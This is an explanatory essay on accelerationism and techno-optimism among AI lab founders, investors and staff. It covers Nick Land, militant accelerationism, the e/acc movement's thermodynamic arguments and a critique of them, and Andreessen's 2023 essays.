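# Accelerationism and techno-optimism among AI company leaders and staff

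## Accelerationism before 2022 and the companies that build frontier AI

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and economic change instead of restraining it. The word comes from philosophy, where it first described an attitude to capitalism. In 2022, a movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc, brought the idea to the technology industry. Its supporters want AI and energy use to grow as fast as possible, with little regulation. Techno-optimism is the looser belief that technology solves more problems than it creates.

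Both beliefs have followers among the people who build and fund advanced AI. Many of them are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work, and some towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best people in almost every field. They disagree about how fast to go. Some hold that faster progress is a moral duty, because every year of delay deprives people of cures and wealth. Others hold that moving too fast could end in catastrophe, because alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, is still unreliable. They call the worst case existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People have disagreed within companies as much as between them, and in 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies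 called for a slower pace.

### What a frontier lab is

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Training means running huge amounts of text and other data through a network of numerical parameters and adjusting them until the network performs well. This takes many thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, which is so expensive that few companies do it. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 as xAI.

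Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, a listed company in which Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in much the same way. Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which first sold shares to the public in June 2026, owns SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic have more unusual structures because their founders wanted some protection against their investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, but donations could not pay for its computing, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that capped what investors could earn. After a reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation still controlled the company, while Microsoft held about 27% of it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Amazon and Google are among its large investors.

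Researchers and engineers fill the core jobs at the labs, and smaller teams work on alignment, security and policy. Staff often move between labs and bring their arguments with them. The labs also pay staff a good part of their wages in shares or similar claims, so an engineer who thinks the company is moving too fast usually has a financial stake in it.

### Why people who feared AI built it

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was the number one risk of the century. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and in May 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk that stopping AI development was almost certainly impossible, so it would be better for someone other than Google to get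 there first. That December the two launched OpenAI with a group of researchers. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a company more firmly organised around safety.

The reasoning is much the same each time. Somebody will build AGI whether or not careful people take part. Whoever leads will set the field's habits and have a say in its rules. Safety researchers need to study the strongest models, because some failures appear only in strong models, and only frontier companies have those models. So careful people should build AGI themselves, and quickly enough to stay ahead.

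Each company founded to develop AI more carefully also adds a competitor. OpenAI's founders meant to counterbalance Google, and the Amodeis then set up a rival to OpenAI. OpenAI's 2018 charter tried to address this problem by promising that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to AGI first. The effect of these companies depends on how soon others would have reached the same point without them, which nobody can observe. If others would have done so within months, the founders did little to speed up AI and gained influence, but if it would have taken a decade, they created much of the danger they meant to manage.

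Self-interest is a poor explanation for the founders' early warnings about AI. Legg and Altman made theirs years before either had a product to protect, and in 2011 there were easier ways to raise money than talking about extinction. Self-interest may explain some of the lobbying since 2023. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports a complaint among onlookers that large labs court regulators to shape the rules in their own favour. Fear of AI did help with recruitment and funding, though, and it came out of an existing subculture. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which began to concentrate on the dangers of AI in 2005, and his writing gave rise to LessWrong, a forum for people worried about those dangers. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, crediting him with interesting many of its builders in the subject,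 helping DeepMind to find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

Effective altruism (EA), a movement close to that subculture, tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Its members compare causes by how much an extra dollar or working year would achieve. Part of the movement ranks AI near the top because even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could save many lives in expectation. Cutting that risk by one in a million is worth 8,000 lives if one counts only the eight billion people now alive, and vastly more if one counts future generations. Critics answer that nobody can measure a change of one in a million, and that multiplying a guess by an astronomical stake can justify almost anything. The argument still influenced where money and people went. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in EA, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the Skype co-founder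 Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on AI risk, led Anthropic's first large investment round. EA also matters to the history of accelerationism as an opponent, and the name "effective accelerationism" is a jab at it.

### Nick Land and the runaway process

The older accelerationism had no connection to these companies. It comes from a passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market or go further into it. They favoured going further, and borrowed from Nietzsche the advice to "accelerate the process". Karl Marx had made a similar argument in 1848, when he supported free trade because it broke up old nations and hastened social revolution.

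Nick Land developed accelerationism into a doctrine. He lectured in philosophy at the University of Warwick in England, where he and Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit in the mid-1990s. The collective mixed French theory with cyberpunk novels, dance music and the occult. In Land's essay *Meltdown*, from the same period, a "technocapital singularity" captures the Earth and markets learn to manufacture intelligence. His writing was not hopeful. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", he wrote in 1994, a line d'Ancona quotes in *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*.

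Land explained the mechanism most plainly in a 2017 essay, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, which the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reposted. He describes capitalism as a positive feedback loop in which commerce pays for industry, industry enlarges commerce, and each turn strengthens the next. A thermostat, by contrast, uses negative feedback to correct changes in temperature. In Land's account, nothing in the loop is directed at human welfare or any goal other than growth. He writes of capitalism, "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master." He calls the resulting breakup of settled customs, borders and institutions deterritorialization, a term he borrows from Deleuze and Guattari.

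Land also argues that deliberation takes time, and that if change keeps speeding up, the time available for a decision shrinks until institutions can only react. By the time people agree that they must act, it is too late to do much. People who want AI to slow down have raised the same serious worry, but they treat it as a reason to start early, while Land treats it as close to proof that nobody will.

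Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams responded to Land from the left in the *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), published on the website Critical Legal Thinking. They argued that Land confuses speed with acceleration. In their view, capitalism moves fast but only within its own limits, producing patent wars, slightly better gadgets and longer working days, while real acceleration would involve steering. They wanted to keep the tools of modern capitalism, from logistics networks to economic modelling, and use them for common ends under some form of planning. Their example was Project Cybersyn, a Chilean experiment in running an economy with computers and a democratic platform. They also explicitly rejected techno-utopianism, writing that technology was necessary but "never sufficient without socio-political action."

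Land replied that the distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration was artificial. He argued that anything able to sustain acceleration is inherently capital, so an anti-capitalist accelerationism cannot gain momentum. This argument is weaker than it looks because it depends on his definition of capital. If a planned economy had raced ahead, he could have called that capital too. His forecast about the movement did better. Benjamin Noys, the critic who gave accelerationism its name, concluded in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) that very few accelerationists who hoped to break through to a postcapitalist future remained.

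Land meanwhile moved to Shanghai, shifted to the political right, and became a leading writer of the "Dark Enlightenment", a movement hostile to democracy and equality. On this view, democratic and egalitarian policies only delay the process. Some in the technology industry took notice. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*. The e/acc movement of 2022 shares Land's picture of growth as a process with its own momentum but, unlike him, it expects people to benefit.

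### The violent far right

Neo-Nazis use the word "accelerationism" differently. In *An Introduction to Militant Accelerationism*, Matthew Kriner of the Accelerationism Research Consortium, which studies political violence, defines "militant accelerationism" as a set of tactics for worsening social divisions, often through violence, so that society collapses sooner. Kriner attributes dozens of terrorist attacks over two decades to the movement. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 devoted a section of his manifesto to the idea.

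American neo-Nazis were urging terror as a way to bring down the system in the 1970s, before the strategy was called accelerationism. The name probably reached them in the 2010s through online circles where Land's later writing overlapped with the far right. Technological accelerationists hope that industrial civilisation will grow without limit, while neo-Nazi accelerationists hope to wreck it, and Kriner also separates the two doctrines. The shared name still causes confusion. When Australia's security agency raised its terrorism threat level in August 2024, its director-general listed "accelerationists" among the threats, meaning violent extremists rather than people in the technology industry. Vincent Lê opens *The No-Human Future* with this episode.

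### Optimism, acceleration and ordinary hurry

In the technology industry, optimism and commercial haste are often mistaken for accelerationism. Techno-optimism is a belief that technology will bring good results, and it does not imply a particular pace of development. In 2019, the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, called for a "science of progress", the study of how living standards have risen and what might raise them again. Someone can share that interest and still want a particular technology to wait for better tests. Accelerationism is a belief about pace, and it does not require optimism, as Land's example shows. Companies can also rush for commercial reasons without holding either belief. A manager may release a model in March only because a rival will release one in April.

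An enforceable agreement that slowed every frontier lab equally would help distinguish managers who hurry only because of rivals from accelerationists and techno-optimists. The managers should welcome it, since it would remove their reason to hurry. The accelerationists should oppose it, because they see the slowing itself as the harm. The techno-optimists could go either way. No such agreement is on offer, so all three can release models at the same time, and an outsider cannot tell them apart from their release dates.

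Moral and financial motives also mix, sometimes in a single document. SpaceX told prospective investors that AGI or superintelligence was close. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (2026), Nathalie Maréchal, a critic of the industry, describes the belief behind that pitch as the view that such an AI would solve humanity's problems, so building it as fast as possible is both a moral imperative and the investment opportunity of a lifetime. Maréchal calls these ideas cult-like and says believers expect a sentient, all-knowing machine, a belief many AI developers would not share. But duty and profit can recommend the same thing even without that belief, and when they do, a speaker's words alone will rarely reveal which one is driving the speaker.

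### Four questions

Four questions do a better job than labels of placing a person in these disputes.

1. How good do they expect AI's results to be? The answer should include the bad tail as well as the likeliest case, since someone can expect abundance and still allow one chance in ten of disaster.
2. How fast should AI go? "Faster" may refer to research, to the building of data centres or to the release of products, and a person may want to speed up one and hold back another.
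3. May anyone slow it collectively, by law, treaty or agreement among companies? This differs from what a person does alone. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking all labs to pause work on the strongest models for at least six months, and asking governments to step in if they refused. Four months later he announced xAI. The two acts are compatible if he wanted everyone to stop and did not want to be the only one who did.
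4. Is the reason moral, commercial or geopolitical? A useful check is what would change the person's mind: evidence that speed costs lives, a rival company slowing down, or a rival country doing so.

Land's position and that of Srnicek and Williams are both called accelerationism, but they differ on nearly every question. Land expects nothing good for people, sees only increasing speed, and thinks collective restraint is hopeless. The fourth question hardly applies to him, because he is predicting what will happen more than arguing for it. Srnicek and Williams hope for good results, want speed with a direction, and want collective control for moral reasons.

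Two imaginary engineers at the same lab, Hanna and Tomas, both think AI will probably cure most infectious diseases and make the world far richer within their lifetimes. Both also put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. Governments propose that all frontier labs stop training stronger models for one year while researchers examine the existing ones. Hanna opposes the pause because she thinks it would cut the risk only to 9.9%, since people learn how strong models fail by working with them. She also doubts that the pause would end after a year, and sick people would have to wait longer for cures. Tomas supports the pause because he thinks alignment research has fallen behind and a year of catching up could cut the risk to 7%. He also notes that extinction, unlike a delay in finding cures, is permanent.

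Tomas and Hanna disagree about speed and collective restraint because they have different estimates of what an extra year would achieve, not because of their hopes. They give the same answer to the first question, for the same kind of moral reason. Evidence could change their minds. Tomas's estimate becomes more plausible if researchers who spend twelve months on an old model keep finding faults that recur in its successor, and Hanna's does if each new generation fails in new ways that make the old findings useless. If the governments drop the proposal, Tomas may well go back to working as fast as Hanna does.

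## 2022: effective accelerationism and its argument from physics

The four founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) took up Nick Land's idea of a runaway process and looked to physics for a reason to help it along. They posted on Twitter as "Beff Jezos", "bayeslord", "zestular" and "creatine_cycle". In May 2022 they published a newsletter on the idea, and Beff Jezos announced it in a tweet. According to The New Atlantis, several users replied by asking, with an expletive, what e/acc was.

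Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist. A forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver had compared recordings of Jezos and Verdon and found that the voices matched. Fortune (2023) described him as a former quantum computing engineer at Google. By then he had left to found Extropic, which designs low-energy chips for AI. About a week later he appeared on an Upstream podcast episode, *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023), with bayeslord, who was billed as his co-founder in the movement and still used the pseudonym.

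Verdon described the founding in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview released on 2 July 2026. The physicist Stephen Hsu and two film-makers recorded it in Berkeley for the documentary *Machine God*. Verdon said he had been working on secret projects at Google, felt watched, and picked a pseudonym that would make people suspect someone at Amazon. He also wanted readers to judge his ideas without knowing his rank. The first post grew out of notes on a long group conversation on Twitter. He then wrote up the movement's principles with bayeslord during what he expected to be his last two weeks of holiday before starting Extropic.

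Verdon adopted the persona partly as a tactic. He told Manifold that Twitter's algorithm pushed every debate towards two extremes, and that nearly everyone in Bay Area AI stood near the cautious one, so he took up the opposite. The founding texts may therefore exaggerate somewhat, but he was still defending the argument from physics four years later.

### The argument in the *Notes*

The argument appeared in July 2022 as a list of short points by Beff Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Condensed, it goes like this:

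1. Matter adapts so as to capture free energy, which is energy that can do work, like the energy in sunlight or sugar, and turn it into entropy, roughly disorder, mostly in the form of waste heat. The universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter has become good at this. Verdon takes the idea from the physicist Jeremy England, who calls it dissipative adaptation.
2. Life is a case of this, because many copies use up more free energy than one. Evolution follows from it, and intelligence is a faster form of the same adaptation, since a clever organism finds resources sooner.
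3. Companies and states are "meta-organisms" that compete for resources. Capitalism moves resources towards the ones that use them well, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, as Land had said.
4. Competition with plenty of variance finds useful things better than central control does. Verdon cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher.
5. People should therefore help the process along and follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations.

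The third point has political implications, which Verdon made clear when he defended billionaires on a podcast in December 2023. Fortune reported that he called their wealth a kind of "proof-of-stake voting", a term from cryptocurrencies for a system in which people who hold more coins have more say. That is a fair description of how markets allocate resources, but it also shows a weakness in calling markets intelligent, since they respond to people in proportion to what those people can pay.

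The last point gives advice, and the others are claims about how the world works. The two most important claims depend on results from England and Fisher, which can be checked.

### What England showed

In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, England (2012) asked how much heat a thing must give off to copy itself. He started from the fact that molecules can reverse any motion they make. If a step releases heat, the reverse step is less likely, because the surroundings would have to return that heat, and the odds against this grow exponentially with the amount. In principle, the enormous number of steps in a bacterium's division could all run backwards, turning two bacteria into one bacterium and some broth. Since that is extremely unlikely, division must release a good deal of heat.

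The version England published in 2013 fits on one line:

ln(g/δ) ≤ βq + Δs

Here g is the rate at which the thing copies itself, δ is the rate at which a copy breaks down into its ingredients, and q is the heat released per copy. β converts that heat into units of thermal energy, the typical energy of molecular motion at the given temperature. Δs is the change in entropy inside the system, and ln is the natural logarithm. If copies break down as fast as they form, g/δ is one, its logarithm is zero, and so the minimum is zero. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) covers this case.

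England applied his limit to an RNA molecule that doubles in an hour and lasts about four years. Copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction supplies about 10, which is barely enough. DNA lasts some 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so the same reaction can't supply enough energy to copy it at that speed. The more durable something is, the more heat it must release to copy itself at a given speed, which may help explain why RNA came first.

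Rearranged, the formula gives the fastest growth that physics allows, which rises exponentially with the heat released. Releasing more heat raises this limit but does not by itself make anything grow faster, though it is easy to see how someone could get from the formula to e/acc. An electric heater gives off far more heat than a bacterium and does not reproduce, and a bacterium that wastes twice as much heat as its neighbour need not divide any sooner. England's own calculation, if anything, goes against the e/acc reading. He estimated that the gut bacterium *E. coli* gives off less than three times the minimum heat, and he was impressed by how little it wastes.

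The formula may constrain even less than that. *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) argues that people misread δ as the death rate. It is the rate of exact reversal, in which a copy turns back into the food that made it, whereas real bacteria die in other ways and leave different remains. Copying and dying are therefore separate processes, and no general law ties their rates together. Kolchinsky put the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula and got a minimum of 7.6 units of thermal energy, less than half of what one molecule of the cell's ordinary fuel provides. The cell actually produces about 330 billion units of entropy per division. England got his much higher minimum from the odds that every protein bond in a cell breaks by itself within 20 minutes.

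Kolchinsky also showed that a copier cannot have both a fixed growth rate and a fixed rate of exact reversal per copy. If it did, the minimum dissipation per copy would rise without limit, with the logarithm of the population, but a real organism dissipates a finite amount for each copy. The simplest reversal requires two copies to meet, so its rate grows with the square of the population.

Verdon could answer that he had England's later work in mind. A forum post, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, traces the e/acc claim to *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, in which England and two colleagues asked which of two states an externally driven system is more likely to reach. In that paper, the answer depends on dissipation along the way, but also on the energy of each state and how easy it is to reach, so a state that dissipates a lot but is hard to reach may rarely occur. The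 *Notes* leave out energy and ease of reaching. They also credit the idea to a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a phrase that combines the names of separate results and that Molly White singles out in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*.

### Direction without speed

Even if a law of this kind were correct, it would be little help in deciding how fast AI should go. Thermodynamics determines the direction of a process but not its speed. A dry log can lie in air for a century if nothing lights it, even though burning it would produce a great deal of entropy and the ash and smoke would not turn back into a log. The timing of such a change depends on sparks and catalysts, and in human affairs on money, laws and habits. The second law is consistent with superintelligence arriving in 2028, in 2128 or never.

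In his 2026 reply, Verdon relies less on England and more on the neuroscientist Karl Friston. He told Manifold that systems persist by predicting their surroundings, so that bad outcomes do not surprise and destroy them. He said this pushes them to become smarter and capture more free energy, so progress runs in the same direction as time. He is preparing papers on this with people from Friston's circle.

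Friston and Verdon use "free energy" to mean different things. Friston's is a statistical quantity that measures, roughly, how badly an organism's expectations fit what it senses, and organisms try to keep it low. The free energy that Verdon wants civilisation to capture is the kind in sunlight and fuel. The two may be linked, but that still has to be proved. Friston's theory also fits poorly with Verdon's politics. Verdon accuses people who fear AI of being unable to live with uncertainty, but in Friston's theory anything that survives does so by avoiding fatal surprises.

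### Fisher's theorem and the case for variance

Gardner (2017), in *The purpose of adaptation*, explains that Fisher proved that the increase in average fitness from natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means the number of offspring compared with the average.

If 50 of 100 microbes leave one offspring each and the other 50 leave three, the average is 2. If the offspring reproduce at the same rate as their parents, the next generation has 50 slow breeders and 150 fast ones, and its average is 2.5, a rise of 25%. Relative to the original average, the two kinds had a fitness of 0.5 and 1.5, and the variance of those numbers is 0.25, which matches the rise. If all 100 had left two offspring each, the variance would have been zero and selection would have changed nothing.

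So Verdon is right that variance speeds up adaptation. But in the generations that follow, the average goes from 2.5 to 2.8 to about 2.9. The gains shrink because the slow breeders are disappearing, so selection is using up the variance. Competition alone does not maintain variety. Mutation has to keep adding it in microbes, as new firms do in markets.

The theorem also covers only the change due to selection. Gardner illustrates this with a population in which selfish individuals do better than their neighbours. Suppose the faster microbes in the example breed fast because they foul the water, and that once they make up three-quarters of the population, every microbe leaves one fewer offspring. Selection raises the average number of offspring by 0.5, but the dirty water lowers it by 1, so the average falls from 2 to 1.5 even though Fisher's theorem still holds.

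Fisher knew this. *Host–parasite coevolution* quotes him arguing that a worsening environment roughly cancels the gains from selection across the living world, and that the evolution of other organisms probably contributes more to the worsening than climate does. Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, restored the terms that later writers neglected. He found that the theorem covers selection that pushes a trait in one direction, but not selection that favours intermediate values.

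AI companies could well be in the same position as the microbes in dirty water. A lab that skips safety tests releases its models sooner and takes customers from labs that run the tests. Other labs then skip tests too, and everyone is worse off, including the lab that started it. Whether this is happening is an empirical question, so one cannot use Fisher's theorem to show that competition is beneficial here.

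### Central control and the worst case

Verdon's argument about knowledge in the *Notes* is a better case for competition than the theorem. He argues that a central authority sees only part of what goes on and works from crude models, that information decays on its way up the hierarchy, and that one corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole system. Economists made similar arguments against planned economies in the 1940s, and the later history of those economies supports them. The argument is strong against officials choosing which AI products people may build, but much weaker against requiring companies to test a model before releasing it, because officials need to know far less to apply that rule.

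Verdon has moved some way towards that distinction. He told Manifold that he used to favour pure decentralisation and now thinks some balance is necessary. He argued that a central authority receives few bits of information and so should send down few bits of control, as a central bank does when it sets a single interest rate. He still thinks that none of the proposed AI rules has the right scope and that having no rules is best for now.

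Hsu proposed an obvious compromise to Verdon, keeping as much variance as possible while trimming the tail in which things go very badly for humans. Verdon answered that nobody can make that trade, because breakthroughs also come from the tails. But people do make it. Limited liability caps shareholders' losses so that they will back riskier ventures, and aircraft makers test new designs under rules that keep most failures on the ground. Verdon could more carefully have said that nobody can tell in advance which AI experiments will have terrible outcomes. That may be true, but it is a better reason to examine all of them closely than to leave them unexamined.

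He also compared caution to keeping money out of the stock market, which keeps it safe but stops it from growing. The comparison fails when a bet can lose everything. Suppose a bet doubles the stake nine times out of ten and otherwise takes all of it. The average return is 80% a round, but someone who stakes everything twenty times in a row has only a 12% chance of having any money left. Evolution continues when a species or population dies out because others remain, but there is only one human civilisation.

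### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the universe did favour civilisations that use more energy, that alone would not give anyone a reason to help. A reader who commented beneath the *Notes* imagined a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Bodies do decay, in keeping with the second law of thermodynamics, but much of medicine consists of preventing or delaying that decay.

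Verdon can derive a duty from this tendency only if he also assumes that what the universe tends towards is good. He defended something close to this in 2026, when he told Manifold that capturing free energy is a better measure of progress than pleasure because physics defines it objectively. He pointed to the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they use. He regards pleasure and pain as noisy signals of how likely a creature is to persist, and he argued that a morality built on pleasure ends in slot machines and drugs.

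The worry about slot machines, which many philosophers share, does not show that energy is the right replacement. A quantity isn't worth increasing just because physicists can measure it precisely. Hsu illustrated the e/acc measure with aliens who visit the solar system and are impressed to find its inhabitants capturing half the sun's output. The aliens would be just as impressed if the inhabitants were slaves, or machines that felt nothing. Verdon addressed the case of unfeeling machines in the *Notes*, where he wrote that "zombie" intelligence would lose out to conscious intelligence in evolution, so nobody needs to worry about it. He gave no evidence for this, and none exists on either side.

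His statements about his own values are more telling. He told Hsu that suffering is not an objective quantity in physics, then said he opposes the people he calls doomers because their policies would cause a lot of suffering and oppression. Asked to describe a future in which a world government controls AI, he said he would rather die than let it happen. These are ordinary, decent moral commitments, and a person whose highest good was persistence or energy would not have them.

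Persistence is an awkward goal for an accelerationist. Verdon said in 2026 that the aim is to make civilisation last as long as possible, and by that standard a risk of ending civilisation counts heavily against any plan. He replies that standing still is the bigger risk, and gives the example of an asteroid that a stagnant society cannot deflect. Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit Earth roughly once in a hundred million years, so a ten-year delay would add about a one in ten million chance of such an impact. His argument works against giving up technology permanently, but it has almost no force against going slower.

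According to Studio Dirt, the early e/acc writers described markets and technology as certain to evolve beyond human understanding, and Verdon still calls progress inevitable. If it is, a campaign for it seems pointless. Verdon replied to Manifold that people can still avoid causing needless suffering on the way, and can choose whether to take part or be left behind, a choice he sums up with the slogan "Accelerate or die".

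The reply is coherent, but if the long-run direction is fixed and only the timing and the suffering are open, then the case for speed rests on those two things and not on physics. Verdon does not always hold to inevitability either, because some of his views make the future depend heavily on what people believe. He believes in "hyperstition", a word from Land's circle for beliefs that make themselves come true, and he thinks people who dwell on AI catastrophe are making it more likely. He also fears that they could win and bring on a dark age.

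### The machine god

Verdon wrote in 2022 that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence. He called himself a post-humanist and argued that consciousness will have to move to non-biological hardware to spread to the stars. He compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. The *Notes* contain no objection to a future without humans, provided that intelligence carries on, though they do not call for human extinction.

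A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a critical post on LessWrong, argued that some of his opponents, the utilitarians in effective altruism, should accept much the same view. If what matters is the total amount of good experience, it makes no difference whether the one having it is made of cells. The commenter had thought the *Notes* were meant to expose this tension.

When Hsu asked in 2026 about people who would veto any future without the human body, Verdon said that wanting one's genes to survive is natural, and that one has to look at the whole. He said people can stay as they are and slowly die out, change their genes quickly with help from machines, or merge with the machines, while wholly synthetic minds develop alongside them. He expects all of these to happen and is "at peace" with them. He also wants alignment to run in both directions, with human culture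 adapting to the persistence of machines. He added that current models have little or no interest in preserving themselves.

In the same month, the OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" asked whether e/acc could end anywhere but in a "machine god". The phrase could mean machine minds far beyond ours, which Verdon says in the interview he expects and does not mind. It could also mean one AI that dominates all the others, which he firmly opposes. He told Manifold that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power between one company or country and the rest, and he accused Anthropic of being obsessed with building a dominant AI. He wants open-source models, personal AIs that people own and control, and a right to computing power modelled on the American right to bear arms.

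His own theory makes that second machine god hard to avoid. In the microbe example, the fast-breeding microbes went from half the population to about 96% in three generations, and nothing in the selection process helped the others recover. If AI systems improve themselves and the best one attracts the most money and chips, competition will tend to produce a single winner. Keeping many rivals would require deliberately holding the leader back or helping the others catch up, and governments are the most likely to try.

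## 2023: venture investors argue that slowing AI is immoral

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a six-month pause on training stronger models, during which labs and outside experts would write safety rules that independent auditors could check. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks.

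No lab stopped. Some objections to the letter were good. Six months was arbitrary, and nobody had a way to check what a lab was training. Chips would also keep getting faster while the labs waited, so the first models trained afterwards could be a bigger jump than usual, with fewer intermediate models to study. The signers could answer that a big jump under tested rules is safer than several small ones without rules, but that assumes six months is long enough to write and test the rules.

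The letter gave accelerationists a definite proposal to attack, and by then they had wealthy allies. During 2023 Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan both put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first popular web browser, and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Tan runs Y Combinator, which funds and coaches hundreds of start-ups a year. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies knowing that most will fail and hoping that one or two will earn enough to cover the losses, so a doctrine that values variance and distrusts rules suits their business. They also had political access that anonymous accounts lacked. According to Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023), Andreessen had influence with Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, and would be a star guest at Schumer's next forum on AI.

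### Andreessen's two essays

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) promised an infinitely patient tutor for every child and an infinitely patient assistant for every scientist, and called the development of AI a "moral obligation". The essay came out on 6 June, a week after the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of five common fears about AI, he accepted only one, that it will help bad people do bad things. He proposed enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence, for instance against hackers and diseases. He thought the greatest risk was that China would win the AI race.

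Andreessen dismissed the fear of extinction as a category error. He wrote that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and that it will no more come to life than a toaster will. But a program can pursue a goal without being alive. A chess program has no feelings about winning, yet it will still take a queen left undefended. People who fear extinction worry that a far more capable program could pursue a badly chosen goal just as steadily. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noticed that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he writes about tutoring but as mere code when he writes about danger.

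Andreessen also complained that people who predict catastrophe offer no testable hypothesis. The complaint is partly fair, but it also applies to his own forecast of cures and abundance, which nobody can fully test without building the systems in question.

On 16 October, Andreessen (2023) developed the moral obligation into a fuller argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which kept e/acc's conclusion but mostly replaced Guillaume Verdon's physics with economics. He argued that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are shrinking in rich countries and resources are limited, in his view only technology can keep growth going. He held that markets find and spread useful technology better than planners do, because buyers and sellers know what people need and that knowledge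 never reaches the planners. He described AI as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and much else. He concluded that anyone who slows AI therefore causes deaths, and that "deaths that were preventable by the AI that was prevented from existing" are "a form of murder".

The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints" that begins with the Twitter handles of Beff Jezos and bayeslord and also includes Nick Land. Andreessen borrowed the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, who thought the machine was using humanity as a temporary host. Andreessen wrote instead that it "works for us", citing centuries of falling prices and rising wages.

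### Growth and welfare

Much of the claim about technology is standard economics. A farmer's first tractor raises the harvest a lot, the second raises it less, and a tenth would go unused. More of the same equipment cannot raise incomes forever, but better tractors and seeds can. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow estimated that technical change accounted for about seven-eighths of the growth in American output per hour of work between 1909 and 1949.

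The link from growth to welfare is looser. Costa Ricans live about two years longer than Americans on roughly a third of the income. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston found that people in the 1960s lived much longer than people in equally rich countries had in the 1930s. He attributed at least three-quarters of the worldwide gain in life expectancy to causes other than rising income, and the likely ones are public health measures such as vaccination and insect control. Preston's finding fits Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology, since vaccines are technology, but it means that technology often improved lives directly, through public programmes, and that not "everything good" depended on growth.

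The long-run gains from growth are enormous. *My techno-optimism*, a reply to Andreessen by Buterin (2023), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, includes a chart of life expectancy over the past century, on which the world wars and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips in a long rise. In *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* (Faster, Please!), James Pethokoukis objects that critics read the manifesto as blind faith in a problem-free future, when Andreessen says he hopes only to make things better as we go.

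Andreessen's argument is weakest where it moves from the benefits of technology in general to developing AI at full speed. Leaded petrol and asbestos were technologies too, and countries that banned them went on growing. He has a better case if AI can do research. Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, suspects in his Noahpinion post *Thoughts on techno-optimism* that important discoveries have become more expensive to find, and a shrinking population will supply fewer people to look for them. Millions of AI researchers could make up the difference. That is a strong reason to want such systems within our lifetimes, but it has little bearing on whether a lab should spend six months testing one first.

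### Costs that prices leave out

Andreessen relies on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that companies keep about 2% of the value their inventions create, while the public gets the rest. He concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". But Nordhaus estimated how producers and consumers share the benefits, and left out damage to bystanders. That omission matters most when a company can cause far more damage than it could pay for.

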